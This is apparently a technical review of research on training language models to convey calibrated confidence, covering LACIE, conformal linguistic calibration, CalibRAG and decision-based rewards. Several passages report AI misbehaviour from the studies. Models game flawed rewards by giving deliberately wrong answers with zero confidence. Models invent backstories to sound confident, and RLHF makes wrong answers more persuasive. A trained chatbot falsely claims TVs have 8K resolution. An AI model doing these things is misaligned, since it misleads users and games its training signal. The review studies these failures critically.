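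The result depends on how Claude interprets the phrases. If it took "I believe" as 90%, the ECE of this paragraph would rise to 0.30. The paragraph also contains the sentence "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland", but Byrne was born in Pretoria. Claude could treat this as two false claims at 50% each, which would make the ECE 0.31, or as one false claim at 100%, which would make it 0.34.

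### The results

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (Meta's own assistant version) | 36.3% | 0.637 |
| Llama 2 fine-tuned on paragraphs by Claude 2 | 39.2% | 0.608 |
| Factuality baseline before reinforcement learning | 38.1% | 0.619 |
| Factuality baseline | 39.9% | 0.601 |
| Distilled model | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| Final model | 46.8% | 0.266 |
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 0.282 |
| GPT-4 asked for probabilities | 76.0% | 0.210 |

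As in the earlier tests, models that don't hedge get a confidence of 1 on every claim. The final model's ECE is less than half the factuality baseline's. It is slightly lower than that of GPT-4 without hedging, though the 95% intervals overlap. More than half of the final model's claims are false, compared with 28% of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 would still be the better source for most people.

Asking GPT-4 for probabilities did little for its calibration. Its claims were 76.0% accurate, so it would have had an ECE of 0.24 if it had stated them all with certainty, and its actual ECE was 0.21. On trivia, GPT-4 hedged much better after seeing eight example summaries, but Band and colleagues don't report testing this on biographies.

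### How far calibration spread to unscored claims

Most of the improvement in ECE came from summary distillation. Before any reinforcement learning, the distilled model had an ECE of 0.301, against 0.619 for the factuality baseline. Decision-based RL lowered ECE by a further 0.035. It also raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, which could account for about two-thirds of that reduction. The distilled model had learned from summaries that attach confidence to every claim, so it had some training in expressing confidence in claims the reward didn't cover. The results are good evidence that this habit carries over to biographies, but weaker evidence that rewarding one forecast per text improves the hedging of the other claims.

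Biographies also aren't very far from the training task. Trivia questions are often about people, and the prompts for both tasks use nearly the same wording to request a paragraph.

The final model's ECE on biographies was about two and a half times its 0.108 on TriviaQA, and between its results on the science and biomedical questions. The comparison with TriviaQA is loose, because the trivia figure covers only a reader's top answer, while the biography figure covers every factual claim. The model's average confidence in its biographical claims was at most 73%, close to the upper limits for the four question sets. Its confidence again seems to have stayed much the same while its accuracy fell.

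A writer that made the same claims and always said "75%" would have an ECE of 0.282, close to the final model's 0.266. One that always said "65%" would do better than both, at 0.182. The final model would beat this second writer on the Brier score only if its accuracy varied between confidence levels with a standard deviation of at least 19 percentage points. Band and colleagues publish reliability diagrams for the biographies and describe the calibration as "non-trivial", a modest claim that is probably fair. The three biographies printed in the paper contain eight percentages, of which four are 75%, three are 50% and one is 90%, so most of the finer distinctions in confidence must come from phrases.

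Claude 2, rather than a human forecaster, read these biographies. It split the text into claims, chose which to keep, and judged how confident each one sounded and whether it was true. The trivia study offers limited reassurance that Claude reads confidence as people do, because the two agreed only moderately there, and Band and colleagues note that biographies contain a higher proportion of verbal hedges. The test also has no later question for a reader to answer, such as whether Byrne was chief designer at McLaren.

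### Vague claims are more often true

The distilled model was more accurate than the factuality baseline on biographies (44.5% against 39.9%), which surprised Band and colleagues. They attribute the difference to a higher proportion of claims that are less precise but still objective and correct. They didn't measure precision, but their trivia results support this explanation. The distilled model was less accurate than the baseline on trivia, so it probably didn't know more facts.

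The two biographies of Byrne show the difference. The factuality baseline wrote that he was born in 1949, joined Williams in 1981, moved to Ferrari in 1994 and left in 2005. All four claims are wrong, though it correctly dated one of Ferrari's championships to 1999. The final model gave no dates. It wrote that Byrne has influenced Formula 1 "over the past few decades" and that his designs helped teams succeed. These claims are hard to get wrong, but they don't tell a reader when Byrne worked for Ferrari.

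Suppose a writer is certain that someone was born in the 1940s and 60% sure that the year was 1944, with the other nine years equally likely. The table compares three ways to express this, with results averaged over many such people. The last column shows the logarithmic penalty for a reader who believes the text and forecasts the year, using the floor of 0.0001 from training.

| Text | Claims that are true | ECE | Reader's penalty |
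|---|---|---|---|
| "Born in 1944" | 60% | 0.40 | 3.68 |
| "60% likely 1944, 40% another year in the 1940s" | 50% | 0 | 1.55 |
| "Born in the 1940s" | 100% | 0 | 2.30 |

The vague text has perfect accuracy and perfect calibration. The text with percentages gives the reader more information and gets the better forecast score, but it has the lowest accuracy because it makes two claims that can't both be true. Claim-level accuracy therefore penalises a writer for naming alternatives, which Band and colleagues' reward encourages, and favours a writer who makes vaguer claims. A forecast score would show that the vague text is less informative, but only if the question is about the year. If the question were whether the person was alive in 1960, the vague text would be just as useful.

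### Choosing how vague to be

Zhengping Jiang, Anqi Liu and Benjamin Van Durme use vagueness deliberately in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. Their method makes a claim less specific until it meets a chosen standard of reliability, which they argue people also do when they are unsure. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answers the question 100 times.
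2. A language model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the program counts how many of the 100 fall in each group.
3. The program starts with the largest group and adds others in order of similarity. If the commonest answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. A set of neighbouring years is easier to describe in one phrase.
4. GPT-4o writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none of the answers outside it. The prompt presents the set as the beliefs of someone who may be mistaken, because otherwise GPT-4o tends to ignore the answers it knows to be false.

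Each question now has a series of claims, from specific to vague. A threshold λ sets how many of the 100 sampled answers the published claim must cover. Jiang and colleagues choose λ using a separate set of questions whose answers they know, whereas summary distillation uses the share of samples without such a check. The calibration step will detect, for example, if claims that cover 90 of the 100 samples are right only 40% of the time.

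The step uses a procedure called *Learn-Then-Test*. For each possible λ, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate on new questions is above a tolerated level ε, and it accepts only thresholds for which the data reject that hypothesis. If R(λ) is the true error rate at the chosen threshold, the guarantee is

Pr( R(λ) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here α is the accepted risk that an unlucky set of calibration questions leads to a bad choice. If ε = 0.6 and α = 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the method's error rate on new questions will be 60% or less. The procedure doesn't need errors to fall steadily as λ rises, which is useful because GPT-4o sometimes writes a claim that doesn't quite match its set. In a manual check of these claims, precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.91.

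The guarantee holds on average over questions from the same source as the calibration set, so it doesn't apply to any particular claim. A reader who sees "born in the 1940s" also can't tell whether the writer was nearly certain of the year or had no idea.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen for being difficult for GPT-4. GPT-4o answers 38.2% of them correctly. The much smaller Llama model exceeded that figure by giving less specific answers. Asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, it first answered Kiev, which is wrong. Its second answer, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong, but its third left out the region and was correct. Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range on both SimpleQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The method also beat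 a version of the model that declined to answer when unsure, by a wide margin on SimpleQA.

An earlier version of *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* lists tolerated error rates on SimpleQA from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest setting guaranteed only that 45% of the answers would be right. The comparison with GPT-4o is also less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o's answers were meant to be exact. The grading instructions accept "Something" when the correct answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" for the author of *The Great Gatsby*, so any model can approach 100% by giving answers that are vague enough.

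Jiang and colleagues therefore also measured informativeness, as the negative logarithm of a claim's estimated probability given only the question. A claim that anyone could have guessed scores low. As the threshold rose, accuracy improved but informativeness fell steadily. When they just asked Llama to be vaguer, it tended to go straight to claims with little content. Their method gives finer control over the balance between accuracy and informativeness, but they didn't test whether people make better forecasts or decisions with the resulting answers.

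Sampling 100 answers for every claim takes a lot of compute, so they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 of the rewritten answers to do the rewriting in one step. They then tested the model on atomic claims from biographies, which it hadn't trained on. The share of supported claims rose, and it rose further when they asked for more certainty. The formal guarantee doesn't apply to this test because the calibration questions came from a different source.

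Some of the rewrites are what a careful writer would produce. The rewriter replaced the false claim that the village of Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district with the claim that it is in a district of Maharashtra, which is true and still useful. Other rewrites remove almost all the information. For the number of one-day internationals that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played, the rewriter wrote "a positive integer". The original claim about the film director Tadashi Imai said he died in 1999, but he died in 1991. At the middle setting, the rewriter placed his death between the 1960s and 2000, which is correct. At the stricter setting, it wrote that the date is "uncertain or not specifically known", which is a new false claim because the date is known and only the model was uncertain.

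## Training on whether a listener accepts the answer

A firm tone, a supporting detail or a remark about where the writer learned something can each make an answer seem reliable, even without percentages or phrases like "I believe". *LACIE* (Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence; Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models to use both these implicit cues and explicit ones appropriately. The training depends on whether a *listener* would accept an answer because of how it is phrased. The listener has a simpler task than Band and colleagues' reader because it gives only a probability of accepting the answer, not a forecast over several possible answers.

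### Judging the phrasing without the answer

The training data comes from 10,000 TriviaQA questions:

1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answers each question ten times. The prompt asks for one or two sentences that reflect how confident the model is and why.
2. A follow-up prompt extracts the short answer from each response, and a program checks it against TriviaQA's list of acceptable answers.
3. The program replaces the answer with a placeholder wherever it appears in the response.
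4. The listener, which is also Mistral-7B, reads the question and the masked response and gives a probability of accepting the answer. Its prompt tells it to pretend that it knows nothing about the world and to accept answers that sound confident.

Band and colleagues only instructed their reader model to ignore its prior knowledge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that this instruction wasn't enough when the same model was both speaker and listener. The listener accepted most of the answers, presumably because it would have given the same ones, so its acceptance showed little about how confident the response sounded. When the answer is masked, the listener has to rely on tone, detail and hedging.

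The program removes only the exact answer, so a listener could sometimes guess it from the rest of the response. Removing the answer also limits the method to responses with one main answer. If a response gave one book a 70% chance and another 30%, a single probability of acceptance couldn't represent both. The responses that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call long-form are only a sentence or two long, and the training checks one fact in each.

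### From ten answers to a preference

The program counts an answer as accepted if the listener's probability is above 0.66, the median across the training data. About half the responses therefore count as accepted, however many are right. Each response is right or wrong and accepted or rejected, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues rank the four outcomes as follows:

- The best outcomes are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects, which rank equally.
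- A right answer that it rejects comes next.
- A wrong answer that it accepts is the worst.

Comparing responses to the same question under this ranking gives five kinds of pair:

| Preferred response | Other response |
|---|---|
| Right, accepted | Right, rejected |
| Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted |
| Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted |
| Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted |
| Wrong, rejected | Right, rejected |

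Ten responses per question make 45 pairs, so 10,000 questions could yield up to 450,000 pairs, though many are ties. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cut each of the five kinds of pair to the size of the rarest, 2,757, which left 13,785 in total. They then trained the writer on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Comparison with a proper scoring rule

The ranking doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. For illustration, let the two best outcomes have a utility of 1, a right answer that the listener rejects a utility of u, between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer that it accepts a utility of 0. Suppose the writer's answer has probability p of being right. Phrasing that gets it accepted earns p on average, and phrasing that gets it rejected earns (1 − p) + up. Acceptance is therefore better when

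p > 1 / (2 − u).

If u is 0.5, the writer should sound convincing when its answer has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. This threshold is close to 0.66 only by coincidence, since 0.66 is a median. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a model that earns 1 for a right answer, earns 0 for "I don't know", and loses λ for a wrong answer. That model should answer when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

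Unlike a proper scoring rule, this reward depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not on its exact value. The table compares the two for an answer with a 75% chance of being right, again with u = 0.5.

| Listener's probability | Decision | Average utility | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Reject | 0.625 | 0.61 |
| 0.65 | Reject | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| 0.67 | Accept | 0.75 | 0.19 |
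| 0.99 | Accept | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A listener's probabilities of 0.67 and 0.99 give the same utility, though a listener at 0.99 expects one error in a hundred and will get one in four. Moving from 0.65 to 0.67 hardly changes the Brier penalty but adds as much utility as moving from 0.10 to 0.99. The reward therefore encourages the writer to separate right answers from wrong ones but gives it little reason to convey exact probabilities.

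Using many thresholds would remove this difference. Imagine listeners whose thresholds t are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each listener, accepting a wrong answer costs t and rejecting a right one costs 1 − t, which makes t the best threshold for that listener. If the text leads all of them to the probability c, those with thresholds below c accept. The average cost is

- c²/2 if the answer is wrong (the integral of t from 0 to c)
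- (1 − c)²/2 if the answer is right (the integral of 1 − t from c to 1)

This is half the Brier score, so the average over thresholds is strictly proper even though each threshold alone is not. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for a game in which declining to answer earns nothing. Under almost any positive weighting of the thresholds, the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true probability that it is right. One such weighting produces the reward Damani and colleagues used, a point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty.

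### An incentive to answer wrongly

In one of the five kinds of pair, the listener rejects both answers and the wrong one is preferred to the right one. Under the utilities above, a writer could score the maximum of 1 every time by deliberately writing nonsense in a tone so doubtful that the listener always rejects it. An honest attempt scores less on average unless the writer is certain to be right.

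The Brier score has the same flaw when it is the whole reward, because a nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets a perfect score. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on four sets of questions, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all of them. They report that models trained on rewards with this flaw sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

LACIE didn't have this effect. On the questions that the trained Mistral-7B answered, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 59% before training. This is probably because DPO used a fixed set of responses from the untrained model, so the writer couldn't generate new nonsense and be rewarded for it. The training pairs also favor a right answer over a wrong one twice as often as the reverse. Reinforcement learning with the same utilities would be riskier, since the writer would keep generating new answers.

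### Results with the simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used the pairs to train Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. The listener was Mistral-7B throughout. They tested the models on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of right answers that the listener accepts. Each cell shows the values before and after training.

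| Model | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Recall | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.15, 0.12 | 0.56, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.55 | 1%, 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.19, 0.12 | 0.55, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.37 | 13%, 35% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53, 0.80 | 0.27, 0.14 | 0.58, 0.84 | 0.30, 0.40 | 13%, 33% |

On average, AUROC rose by 20.7 points and ECE fell by 7.8 points. Before training, the listener could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. A reward that favors separating the two would be expected to improve AUROC more than ECE, though points on the two scales aren't directly comparable. ECE leaves out questions that a model declined. If AUROC counts them as wrong answers that the listener rejects, they account for part of its rise.

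Training the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, without considering the listener, also raised AUROC, but LACIE's AUROC was 13.3 points higher on average. The listener's judgments therefore added to the improvement.

LACIE had less of an advantage over prompting on the largest model, Llama3-70B. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked that model to include a confidence score, the same listener had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.98. Training the base model with LACIE gave 0.84 and 0.40, and training the version Meta had already tuned for chat gave 0.79 and 0.87. The LACIE-trained base model had the best AUROC, but a listener using the fixed threshold would accept far more right answers from the prompted model, with nearly the same precision. LACIE had a clearer advantage on Mistral-7B, where prompting gave a precision of only 0.45.

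The improvement also carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. A model trained to judge such answers rated 55% of Mistral-7B's answers truthful, up from 27% before the training. Training on correctness alone raised the share to 39%. The share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%, so answers with little content could explain up to about a third of the gain in truthfulness. The test doesn't measure whether a listener's probabilities were accurate.

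### Declining to answer

None of the training responses declined to answer, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't directly teach the models to say "I don't know". The trained models still declined some questions, and these were fairly sensible ones to decline. Before this training, Mistral-7B was right on 33% of the questions it later declined, compared with 62% of the rest. It also gave more varied answers to the declined questions when sampled 40 times, a sign of uncertainty.

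But before this training, Llama3-70B had correctly answered 47% of the questions that it declined afterward. The training pairs came from Mistral-7B's responses, so the larger model may have learned to doubt its answers on subjects that it knew better than Mistral did.

When asked which US number one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the untrained Mistral-7B correctly named "Upside Down", while the trained model wrote that it wasn't familiar with her work. Band and colleagues prefer hedging to abstention because a hedged guess would have given the listener a possible answer. The untrained model also claimed that the album had three US number ones, when it had only one. The answer still counted as correct because the check covers only the short answer.

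### The human study

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested whether people would accept fewer wrong answers from the trained model. They took 100 TriviaQA questions, half of which the untrained Mistral-7B had answered correctly, and collected an answer to each from both the untrained and the trained model. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test accepted or rejected each answer as if a teammate in a trivia game had given it. They also reported which questions they already knew the answer to, and the results leave those out.

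| Outcome | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 79 | 78 |

The number of wrong answers that people accepted fell by 47%, from 32 to 17, a statistically significant difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because these counts are small. Treating every answer as independent, a rough 95% interval for the fall is about 12% to 67%.

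The study provides weaker evidence that people kept accepting right answers. The share they accepted fell from 84% to 81%, but with only 37 right answers from each model, the true fall could be as large as 20 percentage points. The number of right answers that the simulated listener rejected rose from about 115 to 173.

Different workers judged the two models' answers to a given question. With only five workers, some of the difference between the models could come from differences in how trusting the workers were. Some of the trained model's wrong answers may also have been statements that it didn't know the answer, which anyone would reject.

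Workers scored 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost half a point for rejecting a right answer, and lost 1 point for accepting a wrong one. On the utility scale above, this is u = 0.25, so the best policy is to accept answers with more than a 57% chance of being right. Workers were told to reject anything below 50%, though, and their pay didn't depend on the score. They scored 6 points on the untrained model's answers and 33.5 on the trained model's.

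This study came closer to testing belief than Band and colleagues' did, because people had to decide whether to rely on an answer without seeing the correct one. But the results show only which answers people accepted, so we can't tell whether they were right 80% of the time when they felt 80% sure.

### Tone and detail as signals

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues labelled 100 responses by hand to find out how the writing changed, without knowing which model wrote them. After training, right answers contained slightly more supporting detail and wrong answers contained less. The trained model also hedged more when it was wrong. When asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the song "Gangsta's Paradise", the untrained model confidently named the wrong film. The trained model was also wrong, but said it thought the film was a Batman movie and wasn't too sure.

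The trained model sometimes became curt when it was right. It answered that the attack on Pearl Harbor was in December, gave its confidence as 100%, and added, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may find this rude.

A different listener might also misread such cues. Some people take bluntness as expertise and others as bluster, whereas "75%" is less ambiguous. A percentage would also survive translation or editing better than a tone. Training with either listener raised Mistral-7B's AUROC, but only to 0.65 with Llama3-8B, compared with 0.74 with Mistral, so the benefit depends on the choice of listener.

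Some confidence cues are false. Before LACIE training, the model said it was confident about Pearl Harbor because it remembered reading about the attack in school. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found such invented backstories both before and after training. LACIE doesn't penalize them, and a response gets the top rank even if a false backstory is what persuades the listener to accept its right answer. The researchers suggest that the same procedure could penalize such claims.

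Confident wording can also make people trust wrong answers, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes, so rewarding acceptance alone would be dangerous. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval made wrong outputs more convincing without making the model better at its task. LACIE avoids encouraging this by ranking an accepted wrong answer last.

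### Later work with listeners

*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for explanations that convince a listener. The model looks at two images and explains which one people would prefer. The listener, a second model that isn't updated during training, reads the explanation without the final answer and gives a probability for each image. The bonus is half the amount by which the listener's probability for the correct image exceeds 50%. On newer images, accuracy was 76% with the bonus and 72% without it, but on an older test set it rose only from 67.2% to 67.4%.

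Their bonus doesn't encourage calibration, though they describe the resulting model as better calibrated. The bonus rises linearly with the listener's probability, so it rewards exaggeration, just as the linear penalty does for forecasters.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses a logarithmic reward for models that work in a team. Apart from a small charge for reading, a statement earns

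0.7 × Σ log₂( P_after / P_before ),

summed over the listeners, where P is the probability that a listener's information gives to the correct answer. Raising one listener from 25% to 50% earns 0.7. Repeating something that everyone has already heard earns nothing and still incurs the charge. The earlier probability is fixed before the statement, so the reward favors the same statements as the logarithmic score that Band and colleagues used.

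In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) first trained the writer on proper scores of its own confidence, rather than adapting it to a listener. They then held the writer fixed and trained a second model, the listener, to use its reported confidence. In a task where the writer answered part of a question and the listener finished it, the final answer was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a similar pair trained without confidence scores. Hiding the writer's confidence from the trained listener lowered accuracy to 50.0%, and replacing it with random numbers lowered accuracy to 49.3%, so the listener had learned to use it.

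The program read this confidence from the model's internal scores for two special tokens and passed it on as a number. When the model had to write its confidence as text instead, accuracy was only 50.0%. The listener also had thousands of training examples to learn from about how far to trust the number, which a person reading a chatbot's answer doesn't have.

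## Scoring the decision a reader makes

Band and colleagues' reward scores the reader's forecast, not the decision she bases on it. The theorem linking calibrated forecasts to good decisions assumes she picks the best action for her forecast, and people often don't. Several newer methods score the decision itself.

### Predicting whether a decision will be right

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program finds documents related to a request and a language model writes its answer from them. The documents can supply knowledge the model lacks, but an irrelevant one can make the model confidently wrong. *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with CalibRAG, a system that predicts whether a user who relies on a given document will decide correctly.

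One of their test questions asks which president was the first to be impeached. The system handles it as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini turns the question into a request for a paragraph about the first president to be impeached.
2. A search program retrieves 20 documents. Its top result covers the House Judiciary Committee's votes against Richard Nixon in 1974.
3. A *forecasting function* reads the request with each document in turn and estimates the chance that the user will decide correctly. It gives its highest estimate, 92%, to a passage about Bill Clinton, which mentions that he was the second president to be impeached, after Andrew Johnson.
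4. Llama 3.1 8B writes guidance from the Clinton passage.
5. A simulated user, also Llama 3.1 8B, reads the question, the guidance and the 92%, and answers "Andrew Johnson", which is correct.

A baseline system used the Nixon document and reported a confidence of 9 out of 10. Its simulated user answered "Richard Nixon", but Nixon resigned before the House could impeach him. If none of the 20 documents reaches 50%, CalibRAG can reword the request and search again.

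Training changes only the forecasting function. The Llama model that writes the guidance stays frozen, so it never learns to hedge. The user sees one number next to the text, the estimated chance of a right decision on one question. The user can't tell from it which sentence to doubt. The function makes this estimate before the guidance is written, so comparing 20 documents takes little compute, but the function can't detect when Llama misreads a good one.

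To make the training labels, Jang and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA and two other question sets and had Llama write guidance from each of the 20 documents. The simulated user answered ten times from each piece of guidance. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, and the label was the fraction marked correct. Jang and colleagues then trained the function on about 20,900 examples with the logarithmic score. These labels measure how often the samples are correct, while the frequencies in summary distillation measure only how often the samples agree.

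The labels come from users who saw only the guidance, but the users in the tests also saw the forecast, which can change what they do. In one test, the simulated user was asked for the current year in the Jewish calendar, saw a confidence of 21%, and declined to answer. If users always decline at 21%, none of them gives the right answer, so showing them the forecast makes it too high, even though declining may have been the sensible decision.

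### What the temperature stands for

The forecasting function has one more input, the simulated user's sampling temperature. Jang and colleagues treat it as a trait of the user, such as risk tolerance or urgency. A low temperature represents someone who wants a quick, reliable decision, and a high one someone with time to explore alternatives. For the labels, they drew temperatures at random between 1 and 2. In the tests, they averaged the forecasts over six temperatures from 1.0 to 1.5 to avoid assuming a particular user.

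Randomness in the choice of words models inconsistency better than it models risk tolerance. A cautious person and a bold one can both be consistent but differ in how sure they need to be before they act. The temperature input does help with inconsistent users, because without it the function was overconfident at high temperatures, where the simulated user makes more mistakes.

### Results

Jang and colleagues compared CalibRAG with Llama models they had fine-tuned either to state their confidence in numbers or words, or to predict whether their own answers were correct. None of the test sets below appeared in training, and the last three are medical. The last column gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to CalibRAG's accuracy on each set.

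| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Best baseline's Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 0.03 | 0.207 | 0.221 | 0.249 |
| WebQA | 44.2% | 0.10 | 0.210 | 0.214 | 0.247 |
| BioASQ (yes/no questions) | 70.8% | 0.24 | 0.261 | 0.346 | 0.207 |
| MMLU-Med | 57.2% | 0.06 | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.245 |
| PubMedQA | 62.2% | 0.23 | 0.269 | 0.395 | 0.235 |

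CalibRAG had the best Brier score and the highest accuracy of these methods on every set. On Natural Questions, its users were right 46.6% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the best baseline. But on two of the three medical sets, the constant forecast would have scored better than CalibRAG. The same was true of Band and colleagues' writer when it moved from trivia to biomedicine.

Choosing a better document explains only part of CalibRAG's gain in accuracy. On WebQA with a different search program, the baseline that states numbers reached 36.0%, while CalibRAG reached 42.0% using the search program's top document and 43.8% after choosing among 20. So 6.0 of the 7.8 points came without reranking, perhaps because fine-tuning had made the baseline's answers worse or because the displayed confidence changed what the user did.

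On HotpotQA, CalibRAG's accuracy was 42.4%, compared with 38.5% when GPT-3.5 ranked the documents by relevance. CalibRAG also beat the baselines when Jang and colleagues replaced the simulated user with either of two other models, but they didn't test it on people.

### Training the wording on human decisions

HD-RL trains a model's wording using decisions that people made. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers short Reddit posts, half written by people and half rewritten by GPT-5.4, and asked which were which. Each post came with a few hints that pointed out features of the writing without giving a verdict. With hints from untrained models, people were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

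Shu and colleagues used 21,263 of these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how likely a person is to call a given post AI-written after reading given hints. They then trained Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, to write hints. Its reward was one plus the logarithm of the simulated probability of a correct decision, with a floor of −5. In a new experiment with 693 people, they estimated the following accuracies:

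| How they trained the hints | People's accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to human decisions | 63.7% (60.4 to 66.8) |
| Simulator fitted to a language model's decisions | 55.1% (50.9 to 59.2) |
| A language model's preferences between hints | 51.0% (47.5 to 54.5) |

The second row shows a risk for every method that trains on a simulated reader. The language model that stood in for people was right 76.4% of the time, probably because it could already recognise AI writing, so its decisions showed little about which hints help someone who can't. To avoid this problem, both Band et al. and LACIE tried to suppress what their simulated readers already knew.

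The simulator's test results are harder to trust. It correctly predicted 71.0% of new decisions, close to the 72.9% that Shu and colleagues give as the maximum. They calculated that maximum by predicting the majority decision for each post and set of hints, then scoring those predictions on the same decisions. Each case has only about four decisions, so this method would give 69% even if every decision were a coin flip. The real maximum must therefore be well below 72.9%, and 71.0% looks too high. The experiment with new participants doesn't depend on this figure.

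It is also unclear how much people learned from the hints. The hint "Look for informal emotive language" implies a human author, and training may have taught Qwen to convey its own verdict through such hints. If so, a plain verdict with a probability might have helped people more, but the experiment didn't test this.

Decisions also have consequences that a reader can't see when she finishes reading. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on feedback from a simulated customer, given either right after the conversation or after she learned whether the purchase met her needs. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while one trained on later feedback said that none did.

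Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the two chatbots. A purchase that failed the buyer's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a purchase that met it scored up to 1 depending on its price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
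| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned how their purchases had turned out. This result is a strong argument for scoring outcomes, and nobody had to state a probability to produce it. However, the method rewards satisfaction, so it doesn't directly reward the chatbot for conveying how likely a claim is.

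### Judging market reports by trades

Financial reports suit this kind of test because investors already act on them, and those decisions can soon be checked against market prices. Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, collected 30 days of morning briefs and closing-bell reports on the Taiwanese market. The morning briefs summarise the previous session and overnight events, while the closing-bell reports analyse the day's trading and look ahead to the next session. For each type, they compared a journalist's text with two versions by GPT-4o, one about the stocks with the most notable trading figures and one about the companies the journalist had mentioned.

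Three experienced investors and three language models chose which stocks to buy or sell based only on the texts. A purchase counted as correct if the stock rose by more than 0.55%, and a sale if it fell by more than 0.50%. Any smaller move counted as an error. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the three investors in each group.

| Text | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
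| Morning brief, journalist | 39–45% | 34–40% |
| Morning brief, GPT-4o, trading figures | 43–47% | 43–49% |
| Morning brief, GPT-4o, journalist's companies | 42–48% | 40–49% |
| Closing report, journalist | 59–66% | 42–51% |
| Closing report, GPT-4o, trading figures | 54–57% | 49–75% |
| Closing report, GPT-4o, journalist's companies | 55–60% | 53–57% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that neither people nor models consistently beat random trading when they had only summaries. The researchers report no score for random trading, so their results can't confirm this. That score would be below 50%, because small price moves count as errors. If a quarter of the stocks had such small moves, random trading would score 37.5%.

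Accuracy was higher with the closing reports, particularly for the language models. The analysis may have helped, but the task was also different, because these reports were used to predict the next day's opening price. All the investors bought more than they sold, so a market that tended to rise overnight would have raised their scores whatever they read.

The experiment had no condition in which people and language models traded together, so it didn't directly test the abstract's further claim that analytical commentary lets teams of the two outperform either alone. The closest comparison is people trading on GPT-4o's reports. All three investors did better with GPT-4o's closing reports on the companies the journalist covered than with the journalist's own, but the language models did even better with the journalist's reports than the investors did with GPT-4o's. The human score of 75%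 belongs to one investor, who scored 42% and 54% with the other two closing reports.

People made only three or four trades per text, or roughly 80 to 120 over the 30 days. Even if every trade were independent, each person's accuracy would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is at least as large as most differences between texts.

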